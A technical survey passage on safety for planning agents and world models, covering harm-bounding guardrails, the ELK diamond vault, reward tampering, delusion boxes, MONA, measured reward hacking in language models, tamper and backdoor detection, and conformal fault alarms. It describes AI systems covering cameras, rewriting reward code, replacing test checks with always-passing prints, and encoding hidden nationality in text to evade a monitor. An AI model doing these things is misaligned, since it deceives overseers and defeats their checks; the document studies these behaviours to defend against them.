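The guarantee holds only if the true theory is among the candidates from the start. It also becomes harder to use as the number of theories grows. With three equally likely theories, $\alpha = 0.04$ gives a guarantee of nearly 88%. With 1,024 equally likely theories, a 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ to be below about 0.00005, which can leave many pessimistic theories in the set.

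Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated slot machine with ten arms and 1,024 possible reward patterns. The agent tried to earn high rewards, but the machine exploded if a reward went above a limit. Over 10,000 episodes of up to 25 turns, a very small $\alpha$ prevented most explosions by rejecting almost every action, so the agent earned little reward. A large $\alpha$ rejected few actions and led to frequent explosions. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed much like one that averaged over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

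The risk limit for each action must also depend on how many actions the agent will take. Even a guardrail with the true theory allowed many explosions when the limit was 10%, because 25 actions with a 10% risk each have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes building such a guardrail from "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop the design further and change the blocking rule. The guardrail withholds an output if

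$$\log\frac{p_{\text{act}}}{1-p_{\text{act}}} - \log\frac{p_{\text{abstain}}}{1-p_{\text{abstain}}} > \alpha,$$

where the two probabilities are the chances of harm if the system acts and if it abstains, and $\alpha$ is now the limit on the difference. This matters when doing nothing is also dangerous. If a kitchen has a 30% chance of flooding anyway and a 32% chance if the robot acts, the difference is only 0.09. A fixed limit of 5% would block every action in that kitchen, including the one that turns off the tap if its own estimated risk is 6%.

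The 2026 paper also proves that, under assumptions about training and about how rare dangerous predictors are, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm despite this guardrail. The proof measures harm against what an ideal reasoner would expect from the available data, not against what happens. It doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computation, or people who misuse the system. The design also depends on a step that separates facts from what people have merely claimed. The paper gives requirements for this step but no finished algorithm.

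A practical guardrail would have to solve several problems described in the 2024 paper. Computing the probabilities of all the theories is usually infeasible, so a neural network would have to estimate them. Finding the most pessimistic plausible theory requires a search before every action. Someone also has to translate a description of harm in ordinary language into an event that can be assigned a probability. The estimates will contain errors, and an agent trained against the guardrail may learn to propose actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates.

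## Plans that look good only in the forecast

A planner can choose a bad plan even when its forecasts are right, because a world model predicts observations, and an observation can look good when the underlying state is bad. For example, a robot rewarded for a clean-looking table could throw a white cloth over the dirty plates, and its model may predict the resulting image perfectly. Model exploitation is different because it depends on a false prediction, such as a plate passing through a closed cupboard door.

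### The vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. It has a camera and many actuators, which people don't know how to combine well. A learned predictor takes the camera's images so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show. People rate some of these forecasts, judging the predicted video because many action sequences are too complicated for them to follow. A model learns to predict their ratings, and a search looks for the actions with the best predicted rating.

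As a made-up example, suppose guarding the diamond gives a 0.90 chance that the camera shows a diamond in the morning, while putting a picture of the diamond in front of the camera gives a 0.99 chance. A planner that scores predicted images will choose the picture, even if that leaves only a 0.30 chance that the diamond is still in the vault.

A more accurate predictor makes this worse, because the planner finds the trick only once the predictor is good enough to forecast that it will work. A crude predictor, trained without any examples of covered cameras, might forecast a black frame for the picture plan, and the planner would then guard the diamond instead.

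Prediction error gives no warning either, because the agent sees the image it predicted. If we measure error as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, the average error is 0.33 for guarding and 0.06 for the picture. An agent that took low prediction error as a sign of safety would therefore prefer the dishonest plan, since its error is about a sixth of the honest plan's.

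A person who watched the whole predicted video might see the picture being put in place. Christiano and colleagues are concerned with planners capable enough to leave no visible sign, for example by swapping the diamond for a convincing fake.

### Model lookahead

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines reward tampering as an agent's inappropriate influence on the process that produces its reward. An agent can change the reward function itself (the program that calculates the reward) or the information that program receives. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular series of moves, so a capable agent could in principle set its own score. A self-driving car that found a fault in its GPS receiver could use the fault to appear to be at its destination without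 driving there.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) proposes model lookahead as a defence against agents that replace their own reward function. Ordinarily an agent receives its reward after it acts. If it has replaced its reward function by then, the new function determines the reward, and a penalty in the old one has no effect. With model lookahead, the reward depends on the future states that the agent's model predicts its plan will lead to. The designers can then "give negative reward for planning to replace the reward function" while the original function still applies. Amodei and colleagues compare this to a person who would probably enjoy an addictive drug once they started taking it, but who doesn't want to become an addict.

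The proposal takes up only a few sentences in a list of preliminary ideas, with no formula or experiment. Everitt and colleagues analyse a more precise version. Let $\Theta_t$ stand for the settings of the reward function in force at step $t$. At step $k$, a standard agent looks for the plan with the highest expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t),$$

where $S_t$ is the state and $m$ is the last step. The alternative is to judge all the predicted states by the present reward function:

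$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k).$$

Only the subscript of $\Theta$ has changed. This version needs no penalty for tampering, because a new reward function does not affect the plan's score. Everitt and colleagues credit the idea to Schmidhuber, who in 2007 was designing Gödel machines, agents that could rewrite any part of their own code.

Suppose a household robot earns one point for each plate that its camera shows in the cupboard, and a program on a nearby computer counts the plates. Its model correctly predicts the results of three plans:

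| Plan | Plates really put away | Score by the function in force afterwards | Score by the present function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put away 8 plates | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Rewrite the program to return 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Hold a photo of 12 plates before the camera | 0 | 12 | 12 |

A standard agent rewrites its reward program. Judging plans by the current reward function removes that incentive, but the robot then holds the photo up to its camera instead of putting the plates away, because the photo makes the program's input false without changing the program.

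### When the present reward function is wrong

An agent that judges possible futures by its current reward function can also preserve a mistake in that function. Everitt and colleagues show this with a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function initially gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. A user corrects the function if the agent passes the user's square. The agent can also flip the sign of either reward by standing on certain squares.

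An optimal standard agent sets both values to +1 and collects everything. An agent that judges plans by its current reward function, and expects a correction to change its later choices, avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that uses its current reward function but plans as though it will always use it has no reason to avoid the user, so it receives the correction and gathers diamonds. Designers therefore have to decide whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let people change it.

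These results depend on assumptions that may not hold in practice. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions, and the reward must depend only on the state. If other people or machines can read the function, for example, an agent might change the function to persuade them that it will cooperate. For an agent that plans around future corrections, the function must also carry no information about how the world will change.

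Another approach is to treat people's corrections as evidence about the reward function they intended. Under similar assumptions, the agent's only incentive to influence the corrections is to make them more informative. Everitt and colleagues warn that this could still lead it to interrogate its user by force. The designers also have to specify how people's corrections relate to their intentions, because the agent can't learn this from the corrections alone. With either approach, the designers still have to specify a good goal or a good way to learn one.

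### The delusion box

The photo in front of the camera is an example of a delusion box. In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, defined this as any mechanism that lets an agent change its own observations before it receives them. If the surroundings send $o^e_t$, the agent observes

$$o_t = d(o^e_t),$$

where $d$ is a program that the agent chooses. An agent that receives its reward as part of its observation can program the box to give it the maximum, 1, at every step.

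Let $P$ be the agent's estimate of the probability that such a box exists, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least $P$. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if everything goes perfectly when there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box once

$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that can earn 0.5 honestly will use the box by the time it is 67% sure that the box exists. If it can earn 0.9 honestly, the figure is 91%.

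Ring and Orseau argue that an agent rewarded for correct predictions will use the box too, because the box lets it replace a complicated world with a sequence that is easy to predict. Of the four types of agent they considered, only the one that seeks as much new knowledge as possible avoids using the box constantly. They also point out that a Gödel machine would not solve the problem, because it protects the reward function, not the observations that the box changes.

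Under certain conditions, a reward-seeking agent that has a delusion box and whose code can change behaves like an agent whose only goal is to survive. It has already secured the maximum reward, so the main remaining threat is that something will alter its code.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed computing the agent's utility from its learned model of the environment instead of directly from its observations. In one example, the environment has three true-or-false variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$. The agent observes $s$ and $v$ but not $r$, and its utility is 1 when its choice $a$ matches $r$ and 0 otherwise. The variables follow a repeating cycle, except that at each step $s$ has a 1% chance of taking the opposite value. The agent can use a delusion box to replace its observations of $s$ and $v$ with any values.

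After a training period in which it learns these rules, the agent computes its utility as

$$u = \begin{cases} P(r=\text{true} \mid h) & \text{if } a \text{ is true},\\ P(r=\text{false} \mid h) & \text{if } a \text{ is false},\end{cases}$$

where $h$ is its history of actions and observations. To score well, it must be confident about $r$, and for that it needs to see whether the cycle has been interrupted. After 50 steps with the box switched on, the chance that no interruption has occurred is only 61%. The agent's model predicts this loss of information, so the agent leaves the box off.

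In the vault example, such a planner would score each plan by the probability that the diamond is there. The forecast for the picture plan includes a picture in front of the camera and a thief in the vault, so this plan scores 0.30, while guarding scores 0.90.

Hibbard demonstrates the approach with examples but does not prove that it works for agents in general. If the environment were fully predictable, the agent would have no reason to keep observing it after learning the rules. The model also has to be accurate, which a short companion page, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, illustrates with the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. The designers must also be able to describe what they value in terms that match something in the learned model.

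### Finding the diamond in the model

In Hibbard's example, a short description identifies one variable, but a neural network's internal state may be thousands of numbers, none of them labelled "diamond". Everitt and colleagues describe how training can change what such numbers mean. One version of a model might represent 90% confidence in a fact as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version might represent it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that read the first number would then encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed.

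The state may also lack the necessary information. Training on observations encourages a model to track the diamond only if some possible future observation depends on it. If nobody ever looks behind the picture, the model can predict every image without representing what is there. MuZero's internal state is even less likely to include such facts, because MuZero trains it only to predict rewards, values and moves.

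Christiano and colleagues consider adding a second output to the predictor, called a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train it on simple scenes where they are sure of the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would fit these training examples:

- A direct translator converts the predictor's internal information about the diamond into an answer.
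- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video.

On the simple scenes, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers, so they have the same training loss. When the camera has been fooled, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". If the people who label the training scenes sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss, because it reproduces those mistakes.

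One possible fix, discussed in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, is to favour reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. But a reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the video, so its answers would vary more without becoming more honest.

Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a method once they find one plausible way it could fail. Their counterexamples therefore don't show that ordinary training would produce a human simulator. A developer with a less capable planner might still find a reporter useful, but would need to test it on staged cases of tampering.

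### When outcomes determine the approval

An overseer can also judge the plan instead of the predicted image. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a training method in which the agent learns from its immediate reward $r^I$ and from an overseer's approval $r^A$, which estimates how useful the action will be later:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \left[r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)\right].$$

The agent gets no credit for what actually happens after the current step. Training therefore gives it no reason to prepare a trick that succeeds later, unless the overseer approves of the preparation.

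One test, Camera Dropbox, resembles the vault. An agent on a grid can push two boxes towards a hole. It earns 1 for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 per step, and the episode ends when a camera detects a box entering the hole. The designers want one box in the hole. But the agent can block the camera's view with a box, which lets it get both boxes in and collect the reward twice.

In the main experiment, Farquhar and colleagues calculated the agent's policy from the exact rules of the grid, so it had no prediction errors to exploit. An agent that optimised over a long enough horizon blocked the camera, while one trained with MONA did not. A longer horizon can therefore make a plan worse even when the forecast is perfect, because the horizon then includes the benefits of tampering.

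In another test, a language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text whether to grant the loan. Farquhar and colleagues made up the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, the model scored about as well as possible without nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

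Farquhar and colleagues then changed how they calculated approval. After the model wrote its summary, a frozen agent completed the rest of the task, and they used the result as the approval for the summary. Multi-step reward hacking returned. The model again encoded nationality in the summary's tone, and the frozen agent's decisions reflected it.

This result is a warning for model lookahead but doesn't test it directly, because the frozen agent acted in the task environment and not in a learned world model. An accurate world model would predict the same profitable outcome, so a planner that scored plans by their predicted outcomes would favour the same trick. Approval has to depend on whether the plan makes sense to the overseer, not only on its predicted score.

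MONA can't prevent a trick that takes a single step, and the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. The agent will also miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise as useful. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they considered the risks from those systems limited.

### Agents trained without an explicit planner

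An agent can learn to tamper without forecasting the effects. If it tampers by chance and receives more reward, ordinary reinforcement learning makes the same actions more likely. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), language models had permission to edit the program that tested their code. During training, they learned to replace its checks with print statements that always passed.

Developers can score every attempt with a protected copy of the original tests, so that editing the working copy doesn't raise the score. This is a simple counterpart to judging by the present reward function, and it doesn't help if the tests themselves are poor.

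Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on. The models then sometimes rewrote their own reward function, which nobody had trained them to do. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports that this happened in less than 1% of cases and that further training against cheating did not eliminate it. The review describes the training conditions as artificial and leaves open whether the same thing would happen under natural ones.

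Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models on text versions of small grid worlds. In one, the agent waters tomatoes but can also step onto a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. The observed reward counts the tomatoes that look watered, and a hidden score counts those that really are:

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
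| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |

Three of the four models earned much more observed reward than hidden reward. But the prompts didn't explain the goal or the reward, so some models may have stepped onto the bucket without understanding what it did. In a different grid world, telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct the goal raised its hidden reward from −9.06 to 21.96. Çağatan and Zhao also found that reinforcement learning widened the gap between observed and hidden reward, but they trained on four grid worlds that didn't include the tomato one.

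Reinforcement learning can also make a model more responsive to what it believes its grader wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on invented documents stating the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task in which they could keep a promise to be honest or break it to finish.

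An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. No sensors or reward function changed in this test, so it is not evidence of tampering. But a model that follows whatever its grader rewards would have a reason to influence the grader if it could.

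### Adding sensors and predicting the state

Suppose the vault's designers put a scale under the diamond. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) explains that a false reading changes only the reading itself, while a real event also changes whatever depends on it. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the weight on the pedestal still drops, so the scale reading no longer matches the camera image.

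The planner now needs a plan that satisfies both sensors, such as one that uses a picture and a stone of the right weight. If each fake works independently 99% of the time, both work 98% of the time, which still beats the 90% for guarding. Guarding would score higher only with at least 11 such sensors. If each fake worked only 80% of the time, one sensor would be enough. The difficulty of fooling each sensor therefore matters more than the number of sensors.

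The calculation also assumes that the planner has to falsify each sensor's reading separately. If all the readings pass through one computer, a single change to that computer can falsify them all. Amodei and colleagues raise the same concern about combining several reward functions, for instance by taking the lowest score, because one bad behaviour may affect them all. Christiano and colleagues support using many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, since a sufficiently capable planner may defeat them all.

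Developers can also train the model to predict the state, not only the image. In a simulator they know where the diamond is, and in a real vault they can open the door on some nights and check. The planner then scores each plan by the predicted location of the diamond. This will catch tricks like those in the training data, but a new trick falls outside the cases that people checked. A written rule against covering cameras has a similar gap, because it doesn't prohibit fake diamonds.

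### Detecting measurement tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four sets of test cases for this problem. One set represents the vault as a list in short Python programs. The list starts with a diamond in it, and then a "robber" and a "protector" run commands that may change it. Three measurements check the shine of the contents, their hardness, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In a successful case of tampering, the diamond is gone, a rock provides the right hardness, and altered code reports the right shine and description.

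The detector trains on 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements are always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones, 10% of which contain successful tampering. The training data doesn't label which ones do. The detector's score, called AUROC, is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen real diamond above a randomly chosen fake result, and guessing gives 0.5.

One method uses failed tampering to detect successful tampering. In some untrusted programs the three measurements disagree, which suggests that something has interfered with at least one of them. The method trains a small classifier to distinguish these programs from trusted ones, using the internal activity of a language model trained to predict the measurements. If successful tampering produces similar internal activity, the classifier can flag it even though all three measurements agree.

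Four methods clearly beat simple baselines on the diamond programs. On a set of stories about an AI that may deceive its auditors, the method based on failed tampering worked best but was still far from perfect. In the most realistic set, the task is to tell whether a function that passes its tests is correct, and none of the methods came close to matching a detector trained on the true answers.

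Later work has mostly tested a related idea, which is to detect when a predictor makes a forecast for an unusual reason. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the aim of distinguishing a forecast in which the diamond really stays in the vault from one in which it only appears to. On trusted nights, the predictor forecasts a diamond on camera because there is one in the vault. If it makes the same forecast for a different reason, it might be possible to detect the difference in its internal activity.

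Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer questions correctly when a prompt contained certain names and to use a faulty rule when it contained others. The best anomaly detector had an average AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral 7B but only 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B, and no detector worked on every task. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, report better results for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. Their method makes many small changes to a model's parameters and checks whether its loss on a new input rises and falls with its loss on trusted inputs. It scored at least 0.98 on several types of backdoor in language models, including some designed to evade detectors that read internal activity. Neither study involved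 tampered sensors, so it is unknown how well these methods would protect a vault.

A planner that considers many plans also gives the detector more chances to miss one that involves tampering. Suppose a detector catches 98% of tampering plans and the planner considers 100 of them. If the misses are independent, the detector has an 87% chance of missing at least one, and the planner will choose a missed plan because it has the highest predicted score. Developers can reduce this risk by running the detector only on the plan the planner has chosen, and stopping for a human inspection if the detector flags it. If the planner instead moves on to its next-best plan after each flag, it will eventually find one that the detector misses.

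## Turning prediction error into an alarm

A trick that the model has correctly forecast produces no prediction error, but most faults are not part of anyone's plan. When a motor weakens or a gripper drops a cable, the observations move away from the forecast, and an agent can detect the fault by measuring the gap, as control engineers do with the residuals of a Kalman filter. With a learned world model, the procedure is:

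1. Train the model on normal runs.
2. Before each step, forecast the next observation and how widely it might vary.
3. When the observation arrives, measure the error.
4. Divide the error by the predicted spread.
5. Average the result over a short window of recent steps.
6. Sound the alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

A model trained on data without failures always predicts that the cable will stay in the gripper. This is a flaw when the model is used for planning, but it is useful for an alarm because the prediction error is large when the cable falls.

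### From an error to a score

For a single measurement, the score is the normalised residual,

$$z_t = \frac{|o_t - \hat o_t|}{\sigma_t},$$

where $\hat o_t$ is the forecast and $\sigma_t$ is the predicted standard deviation. Suppose a robot forecasts that it will be 2.00 m from a wall, with a spread of 0.10 m, and its sensor then reads 2.35 m. The error is 0.35 m, or 3.5 standard deviations. On a slippery floor, where the model predicts a spread of 0.50 m, the same error would be only 0.7 standard deviations.

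If the errors follow a normal distribution and the predicted spread is right, a residual of 3.5 or more occurs about once in 2,150 readings. A robot that takes 20 readings a second would get about 33 of these an hour with nothing wrong. In practice the number could be much higher or lower. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) points out that real errors are usually not normally distributed, so a learned standard deviation can be unreliable even with unlimited data.

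Most agents make several measurements at once, and their errors are often related. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

$$D_t = \sqrt{(e_t - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (e_t - \mu)}.$$

Here $e_t$ is the list of errors at step $t$, $\mu$ is their average in normal runs, and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much each error varies and which errors rise and fall together. Suppose a robot carries a tray with two grippers. When it runs slightly late, both grippers lag behind their forecasts, so their errors have a correlation of 0.9. If both lag by 2 standard deviations, the distance is 2.1, which is normal, but if one lags by 2 and the other is ahead by 2, the distance is 8.9. Each gripper's error is the same size in both cases, but the second combination suggests that the tray has slipped.

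The matrix is hard to estimate when there are many measurements. For 1,000 image features it contains about half a million separate numbers, and a few dozen normal runs can't determine them all.

For text, the score can be the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual output. Some commands, such as one that prints the time, have unpredictable output and so score high even when they work. Subtracting the average score expected under the model's predictions makes their scores comparable with those of commands whose output is nearly certain.

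Averaging over a window keeps a single odd reading from sounding the alarm. With an accurate spread, the normalised residual averages 0.80 in normal operation. One reading of 3.5 raises a 20-step average only to 0.94. If a fault keeps the residual at 3.5, the average passes 1.5 after six steps, or 0.3 seconds at 20 readings a second. A longer window suppresses more noise but delays the alarm.

### Setting the threshold

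Conformal prediction sets the threshold from the scores of normal runs that the developers kept out of training. It doesn't assume any particular distribution of errors. The developers give each run one score, usually its highest smoothed value, and sort the scores. With $n$ runs and a permitted false alarm rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the score at position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

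from the bottom, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and a rate of 5%, this is $100 \times 0.95 = 95$, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score.

The rule works because a new normal run is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking that includes it. Its score exceeds the 95th smallest score only if it takes one of the top five places, which has a 5% chance of happening. Over 200 new normal runs, the developers should therefore expect an average of at most 10 false alarms.

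With 7 earlier runs, a new run's score is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to eighth. Even if the threshold is the highest earlier score, the new run has a 1 in 8 chance of exceeding it, so no finite threshold can guarantee a false alarm rate below 12.5%. A 5% guarantee requires at least 19 earlier runs, and a 1% guarantee requires at least 99.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the developers might have collected. Angelopoulos and Bates show how the real false-alarm rate varies from one set to another. With 99 calibration runs and a target of 5%, the rate lies between about 2% and 9% nine times out of ten, so the expected number of false alarms in 200 normal runs could be anywhere from 4 to 18. With 999 runs, the range narrows to about 4% to 6%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest that about 1,000 examples are enough for most purposes, but few robotics teams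 have that many runs to spare.

All of this assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs. A worn gripper, a new operator or different lighting can break that assumption. If the distributions of new and calibration runs differ by a total variation distance of 0.02, a 5% false alarm rate can rise to about 9%, according to a bound Angelopoulos and Bates describe. Giving recent runs more weight can limit the damage when conditions change slowly, but it reduces the effective number of calibration examples.

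False alarms can also be concentrated in one kind of run, even when the overall rate is acceptable. If 5% of normal runs involve glass jugs, and all of those runs but no others set off the alarm, the overall false alarm rate is 5%. Developers can set a separate threshold for jugs, but they need enough normal runs with jugs to set it.

The guarantee doesn't limit missed faults. If the scores were random numbers, the false alarm rate would still be 5%, but the alarm would also catch only 5% of the faults. Developers who have examples of faults can set the threshold to limit missed faults instead. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) set a threshold that lets no more than a chosen share $\epsilon$ of unsafe situations pass without an alert, using as few as $1/\epsilon$ examples. They applied it to a driver warning system and to robotic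 grasping. With $N$ unsafe runs, the lowest miss rate that developers can guarantee is $1/(N+1)$, according to *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025). With 25 unsafe runs, that rate is 3.8%, and the guarantee covers only faults like those in the examples.

### Two arms and a cable

*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of alarm on a two-armed robot that plugs in data-centre cables. A technician controlled the robot from more than 7,000 miles away. The main failure was dropping the cable. Runs lasted from 18 seconds to 3 minutes.

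Their world model takes in gripper camera images, joint positions, and recent actions. A frozen image encoder from NVIDIA compresses the images, which leaves only about 570,000 parameters to train. They trained and validated the model on 83 normal runs. The model predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the next compressed image.

The team compared two scores. The first was the prediction error, the squared difference between the predicted and actual compressed images. The second was the model's uncertainty, the average of its predicted standard deviations. The uncertainty score doesn't use the next observation, but it can still respond to a fault because the model's input includes recent observations, and its predictions may become less certain when these look unfamiliar. Training on normal runs doesn't guarantee that they will.

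The team smoothed each score over 50 steps, with the most weight on recent ones, and took the highest value in each run. They set the threshold for a false alarm rate of 15%. For testing, they had 14 other normal runs and 9 failed ones. They reshuffled the normal runs 32 times, each time using 7 to set the threshold and 7 to test it. The percentages of runs classified correctly were:

| Score | Normal runs (7) | Failed runs (9) | All |
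|---|---|---|---|
| Model's uncertainty | 87.9% | 95.1% | 92.0% |
| Prediction error | 88.3% | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| How unlikely the observation is under a model of normal ones (logpZO) | 86.8% | 91.3% | 89.3% |
| Error in redrawing the current image | 80.6% | 45.8% | 61.0% |
| Random scores | 55.3% | 25.7% | 38.7% |

Ward and colleagues suggest that uncertainty did better because an unusual situation can match the forecast by chance, while a wide predicted spread more reliably signals an unfamiliar situation. The evidence for this is weak. With 16 runs in each test, the gap between 92.0% and 87.9% is less than one run. Prediction error also came third, behind logpZO, which makes no forecast. The team did not divide the error by the predicted spread, so the experiment doesn't show how the full normalised residual would have performed.

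The thresholds were unstable too. With 7 calibration runs and a limit of 15%, the conformal rule sets the threshold at the highest of the seven scores, so one unusual run can determine it. For the uncertainty score, the share of normal runs classified correctly had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points across the splits.

In one failed run, the uncertainty score was lowest when the robot held no cable. It rose during several abandoned attempts to grasp one, which were harmless but rare in the training data. It then rose quickly when the robot began to pull on a cable that was already plugged in, before the cable fell. Once the cable had fallen out of view, the score returned to normal. An alarm based only on the latest value would have switched off while the cable was still on the floor.

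### A crane watched from outside

Some machines have no suitable sensors, or their owners don't allow outside access to them. In *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026) built an alarm that can monitor such a machine using only external cameras. They tested it on a robotic crane with separate motors for turning the crane, raising the boom and winding the cable. The load swings freely, which makes its movement hard to predict.

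AWARE combines two signals:

- **Changed properties.** A network called the estimator reads the last 64 steps of movements and commands, about 3 seconds, and produces a list of numbers that describes the machine, including the strength of its motors and the mass of its load. The signal is the Mahalanobis distance between this list and the lists from normal runs.
- **Prediction error.** A world model forecasts the crane's next position and speed, with a spread. AWARE divides the error by the spread, averages it over 20 steps, and again computes the Mahalanobis distance from normal runs.

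The alarm sounds if either signal exceeds its threshold. The team trained both networks in a simulator, varying the motors' strength from 50% to 150% of normal, along with their inertia and the load. Neither network needed examples of faults on the real crane.

The world model also receives the list of properties as input. If AWARE kept updating this list, the model would adjust to a weak motor and correctly predict the resulting slow movement, so the error would disappear. The team therefore held the list at its normal value. In one version of AWARE, updating the list lowered the average precision of the prediction error signal from 0.90 to 0.81 with accurate measurements, and from 0.59 to 0.50 with cameras.

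Average precision summarises how often alarms are right as the threshold falls and the detector catches more faults. A perfect detector scores 1, and assigning scores at random achieved 0.17 in this test. A normal run counted as correct only if the alarm never sounded, and a faulty run only if it sounded during the fault.

Five people operated the crane for 240 runs. Nothing was wrong in 80 runs, something struck the load or its cable in 40, and one motor ran at 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of its normal speed in 120. The team recorded every run with both a very accurate motion capture system and ordinary cameras, which are much noisier. The best competing method was Robotic World Model (RWM), an existing design that the team adapted to produce the same two kinds of signal.

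| Detector | Motion capture | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|
| AWARE, both signals | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| AWARE, changed properties only | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| AWARE, prediction error only | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| RWM, both signals | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Prediction error of a tuned physics simulator | 0.77 | 0.45 |

Prediction error was the better signal with accurate measurements, but it lost almost half its average precision with cameras. Noise affected the estimate of the machine's properties less because that estimate draws on a longer history. The estimate mostly caught motors running at 75% or 50%, which were within the range of the training simulations, and was less reliable for motors at 25% or 0% and for collisions. Prediction error caught more motor faults as they became more severe, and it was much better at catching collisions, which are brief and do not change the machine itself.

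The estimate also identified which motor was weak in 88% of cases with cameras and 93% with motion capture, although it took about 4 seconds to settle after the fault began.

Using the Mahalanobis distance mattered more than dividing by the spread. Without the division, the average precision of the error signal fell slightly, from 0.90 to 0.88 with motion capture and from 0.59 to 0.55 with cameras. Replacing the Mahalanobis distance with an ordinary distance lowered the combined score from 0.92 to 0.83 with motion capture and from 0.77 to 0.67 with cameras, averaged over two versions of AWARE. Scaling each measurement by its normal variation recovered most of this loss, so accounting for correlations added little here.

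This is stronger evidence than the cable experiment because the test included 15 times as many runs. But it comes from one crane, and the team excluded runs in which a camera was blocked or lost sight of the load. Beddow and colleagues also warn that a harmless change in working conditions could trigger false alarms, because AWARE compares everything with a fixed set of normal runs.

### Known and unknown failures

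A model trained only on normal runs can't distinguish a familiar problem from a new one. Ho and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, added a second world model, trained only on known failures. In their task, a robot had to point its camera at industrial gauges. The known failures were gauges that were hidden or seen from too wide an angle. The unknown cases involved glare, shadows and blur, which were not in the training data.

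Each model has its own conformal threshold, and the system classifies a video by which model predicts it well:

| Success model's error | Failure model's error | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Below threshold | Above threshold | Success |
| Above threshold | Below threshold | Known failure |
| Above threshold | Above threshold | Unknown |

If both errors are below their thresholds, the system waits for more evidence.

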